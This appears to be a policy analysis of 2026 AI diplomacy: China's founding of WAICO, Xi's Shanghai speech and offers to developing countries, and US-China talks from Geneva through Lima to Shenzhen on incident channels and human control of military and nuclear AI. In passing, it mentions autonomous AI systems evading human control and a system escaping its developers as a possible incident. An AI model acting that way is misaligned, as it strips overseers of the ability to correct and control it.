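This framing describes the rivalry fairly but largely leaves out the countries China was mainly addressing. Whether Zambia or Laos would gain anything from the plan is a separate question from whether Beijing and Washington agree.

For nearly a year no country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization. In June 2026, CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, still described Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's conference. Twelve of the founders were Asian and ten African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the others included Russia, Serbia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela and Cuba.

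The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, now known as WAICO, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) noted, WAICO is outside the UN system. In 2023, China had backed discussions within the UN framework on an international institution. The institution it built is headquartered in China, though China has not abandoned the UN.

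The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, one more than the original 29 signatories and these eight combined. Either another country has joined or the original 29 did not include China.

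In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, Guo also promised that WAICO would focus on "practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South". He did not mention testing, incident reporting or limits on dangerous systems. The agreement is a treaty, unlike the 2023 Initiative, but its official summaries contain no safety duties for members.

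### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), divides his speech into four points: open innovation, risk control, exchange between civilisations and better global governance.

Xi went somewhat further on risk than the 2023 text. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In the same point, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Many observers took this as criticism of American export controls, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*. The 2023 text had kept the safety proposal and the complaint about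 access separate.

IntelliNews also wrote, citing the readout, that Xi's warning systems were meant to guard against autonomous systems evading human control. The English readout is less specific. It mentions abuse and malicious use, then human control in general, so it is weak evidence that Xi is thinking of AI escaping its developers.

Xi's offers to developing countries were more concrete:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years
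- AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

The SCMP presumably covered a speech by China's leader to a major conference, but open web searches don't bring up its reports on the speech or on the signing. Other outlets' headlines differed considerably. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) was conciliatory, while the IntelliNews headline was about a challenge to the United States. Both articles reported the remark on national security. The readout is the better source for that remark, although it is the government's own summary and not a transcript.

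### An offer and a bid for influence

Many developing countries lack trained people and access to advanced AI, and China is offering some help with both. China and Zambia had already set up a group at the UN to promote AI capacity-building, and the group had grown steadily by May 2025, according to China Daily (2025). WAICO's membership is modest evidence that governments value the offer. Many members are close to Beijing, but Vietnam and Brunei signed despite their maritime disputes with China.

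The scale is small, however. If a hundred countries shared the 5,000 training places equally, each would get ten a year. The readout includes no budget and no promise of chips or computing power, which are much harder for a poor country to obtain than a seminar. Better evidence of a real offer would be filled training places, staffed and funded centres, and courses that teach people to build and adapt AI systems rather than only use Chinese ones.

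The sceptics focus on what China gains in return. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, calls the effort "largely self-serving" and describes it as a way to catch up technologically and export illiberal values. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argued in May 2026 that Beijing hopes to win support in the Global South for a state-centred model as Washington withdraws from international talks on technology norms.

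In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls, so countries that adopt the models may import the censorship too. If she is right, supplying these models abroad could break China's 2023 promise not to use AI to manipulate opinion in other countries, whatever Beijing intends. Researchers can test this by asking the models about subjects China censors, in the languages of the countries that receive them.

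George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group gave a more commercial explanation. He told KrASIA, in *Xi dabbles in AI diplomacy at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*, that Beijing sees a chance to look like the steadier partner while emerging countries are unsure whether American export controls will cut them off from Anthropic's Claude models. If he is right, the offer wins influence because it is useful, so evidence that the training is real would not refute the sceptics.

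WAICO's rules and conduct will be better evidence than either side's speeches. The sceptics' case would be stronger if China held a veto or controlled the budget, if assistance depended on buying from Chinese companies, or if members who opposed Beijing at the UN lost their training places. It would be weaker if members could choose their suppliers and outvote China. China has said more countries are welcome. An application from a close American ally would test whether WAICO is more open than the "exclusive groups" China complained about in 2023.

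## US–China government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, that their officials should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The two sides took six months to settle an agenda. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the two governments' first talks devoted to AI, and did not hold another round while Biden was president.

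### Geneva

Han's preview in the SCMP that morning, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, was based largely on briefings from senior American officials. Han wrote that the delegations would compare how they define "risk" and "safety", explain how they deal with AI's dangers at home, and exchange views on international governance. The Americans ruled out joint research and did not expect a joint statement. They also said their technology restrictions, which since October 2022 had limited sales of advanced chips to China, were "not up for negotiation".

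Each government also wanted to be seen taking part in the talks. One American official told Han that other countries would find the US approach to AI more credible if Washington engaged seriously with China on safety. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought that Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. According to the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, the Americans mainly wanted to discuss managing frontier models, while the Chinese would rather have discussed developing AI together.

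Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The White House had announced that Commerce Department officials would join them. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

Han named two Chinese bodies that would attend, the Foreign Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Six attended, and Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, listed the other four as the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. Han's list was correct but incomplete, and it suggested a delegation of diplomats and planners when the group also included people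 who write and enforce China's AI rules. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

### Five accounts of the meeting

The American readout is Watson's statement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout is available in English in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The Associated Press (AP) reported on both, and the SCMP followed with an editorial.

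| Account | Level of the talks | American complaint | Chinese complaint | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCMP preview | "High-level" | Planned, about China's use of AI | None mentioned | An "exchange of views" |
| American readout | No label | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | Omitted | "Candid and constructive" |
| Chinese readout | No label | Omitted | American "restrictions and suppression" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |
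| AP | "High-level" American envoys | Misuse of AI by China and others | American "restrictions and pressure" | "Candid and constructive" |
| SCMP editorial | "High-level delegations" | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on AI | A "positive start" |

Each government published only its own complaint. Watson's statement accused China of misusing AI, and the Chinese version protested against American restrictions. Keaten and Chan reported both complaints for AP in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The South China Morning Post's editorial also included both, despite its cheerful headline.

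However, the editorial was more optimistic than the evidence justified. It took the word "constructive" from the readouts, but that is a standard diplomatic courtesy, and Watson had paired it with "candid", which usually means the two sides disagreed. They did reaffirm what their leaders had agreed in November, and the Americans wanted to keep lines of communication open. But neither readout gave a date for a second meeting.

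Global Times' coverage was gloomier. It reported the readout and then quoted Chinese scholars who blamed Washington, including Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University, who said the United States tended to "weaponize AI". The SCMP's preview and editorial contain nothing as partisan.

"High-level" is the weakest detail in the SCMP's coverage. AP also used the phrase, but neither readout does. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore think tank, called the participants "mid-level officials", which fits their jobs better. Yang ran one department of a ministry, Chhabra was a senior director on the NSC staff, and Center was an acting envoy. None of them could have changed his government's policy on chips or weapons during the talks.

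The English wording of China's protest also varies by translation. Global Times uses "suppression" where AP and RSIS use "pressure", and "firm stance" where the SCMP uses "solemn position", so it helps to name the version when quoting the protest.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Han's preview also covered military AI, which was not really on the Geneva agenda. Observers told her that both governments would probably favour requiring human input in decisions about nuclear warheads and autonomous weapons, but had not publicly agreed to this. Zhao said that China's policy specialists supported keeping humans in the loop and limiting AI in nuclear systems, but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. He did not expect the talks to cover it much.

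In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS reported that a State Department official had publicly urged China to make the same commitment earlier in May 2024. RSIS thought the matter urgent because China's arsenal was growing quickly, from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024. The United States had 3,708 warheads.

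That September, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. The blueprint, which is not legally binding, covers military AI in general and includes a passage on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, although it had backed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague, the year before.

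Two months later China accepted a narrower version from Biden. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. China's Foreign Ministry included the same commitment in its readout. Both governments also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

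Zhao's remark in May was a fair description of Beijing's position at the time, but that position later changed, most likely because the Lima sentence required very little of China. It was one line in a bilateral summary, and China did not have to join an American-led group or adopt a new practice. China has never suggested that it wants a machine to decide on a nuclear launch.

The statement leaves out most of what worries specialists. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, which the American promise of 2022 does cover. An AI early-warning system could mistake a satellite launch for an attack, and a general with ten minutes to respond could trust it and recommend firing. This would not break the Lima commitment, because a human would have made the decision. The two governments did not define "control" or create a way to check each other's command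 systems. Only the general line about prudence applies to conventional weapons, including drones that choose their own targets.

Nothing more specific had followed by May 2026, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). That article appears to be a Nigerian site's copy of another newspaper's piece. Both readouts are public and better sources for the commitment than any press report. Han's preview is still worth citing because it shows how unlikely an agreement looked six months beforehand.

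### The talks resume

More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official talks on AI. RSIS had warned in 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, gave News Times another reason for the gap. He said the Americans had been relaxed about including China in safety discussions partly because they were confident of their lead, and that DeepSeek's release of a powerful model in early 2025 made them more competitive.

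By May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, fear of cyberattacks was adding pressure for talks. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to catch up soon. It thought the administration was right to put AI on the agenda, though it acknowledged that some former American officials were sceptical of an official dialogue. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min.

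The SCMP presented the same summit as part of a race. Quaggin's *China and US in AI revolution race as tech rivals battle* opens at a New York ceremony for Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia. The headline and summary describe a contest for supremacy in which AI was "certain to be a point of negotiation", and do not mention that either side was worried about the technology itself.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for talks in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

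China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) left out the ministry's qualification, so her readers would have thought this was their first discussion of AI. Diplomats and national security staff had led the Geneva talks. The ministry's wording shows that AI was now one item in a trade negotiation, alongside tariffs, and the officials in charge could more easily trade it against something else.

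Trump seemed to contradict his own negotiators. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). A few hours later, Roytburg reported, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control, which was not the position Trump had attributed to him.

On 26 September the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but described the dialogue differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that it would meet "by November". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round "in November".

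The dialogue's name can easily mislead people who work on AI safety. They use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are discussing the loss of control to a superhuman system. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name, but Chinese state media did not adopt it for China's own position. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the leaders' next meeting, in November, Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence".

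The incident channel was still unfinished six weeks later. The Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said in a speech that the two countries were still establishing it. On 17 November, AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the coming summit in Shenzhen as an attempt to bring the hotline "closer to fruition". The governments had yet to explain what counts as an incident. A stolen model, a cyberattack by an AI agent and a system that escapes its developers' control could all count, and a company might know about any of them well before its government did.

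### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The only joint outcome was an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports this agreement.

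The following day Bessent announced something more specific. He told the American channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his words. He gave at least two versions of the agreement:

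- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human.

Read literally, the first would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation. Both require only that a human be "involved", a weaker word than the "control" in the Lima statement.

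The Chinese readout does not mention any agreement on military AI. Xi's line about human control is general, and he had said much the same in Shanghai in July. The presidents may have agreed and China may have chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as a commitment. The Lima agreement is better documented because both governments put it in writing. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

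BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is not in the Chinese readout or in the remarks by Bessent that Reuters quoted, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Bessent did not mention one in his speech or in his remarks after the summit, and neither did the Chinese readout. Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams needed to keep up, which may hint that officials had fallen behind their leaders. The officials could have met without an announcement, or both governments may have let the summit replace the session.

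The dispute over chips continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the summit that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The two sides had made the same complaints in Geneva. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

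### Forecasts from unnamed sources

Governments reveal little about these talks in advance, so reporters depend on anonymous officials. In 2024, Han's sources correctly told her to expect an exchange of views, an American complaint about China's use of AI and no joint statement. But they were describing their own side's plans, and officials have an interest in lowering expectations before a meeting that may produce nothing.

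All the unnamed officials in Han's article are American. It quotes no Chinese officials, and its account of Beijing's motives comes from two US think tanks. The article is a reliable guide to what Washington wanted from the Geneva talks, but it offers only informed guesses about Beijing's aims. Hong Kong's state secrets law gives SCMP reporters a reason to be careful with Chinese sources, but one article can't show whether the law had any effect here.

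A more recent example is The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), published on 23 October. Its headline cites unnamed sources, and the summary under it reports discussions about making cooperation on AI "a potential deliverable" in Shenzhen, meaning a result the leaders could announce. The story may well come from the SCMP, since The Star republishes many of the paper's articles, but the headline lacks the "reports SCMP" that The Star includes in some of those cases. Until someone checks the credit at the end of the full article, the story shouldn't be cited as the SCMP's.

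The forecast was about half right. AI featured in the Shenzhen talks, and Bessent presented an agreement on it as a major result. But China announced no such agreement, and the two governments published no joint text on AI.

Reuters did better in July with a claim that was easier to check. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters the two countries would hold AI talks in September, probably before Xi's visit to the United States. Readers knew the number of sources, and by the end of September they could see that the sources had been right about both the month and the order of events. A "potential deliverable" is much harder to get wrong, because the October summary would have been just as accurate if the leaders had announced nothing.
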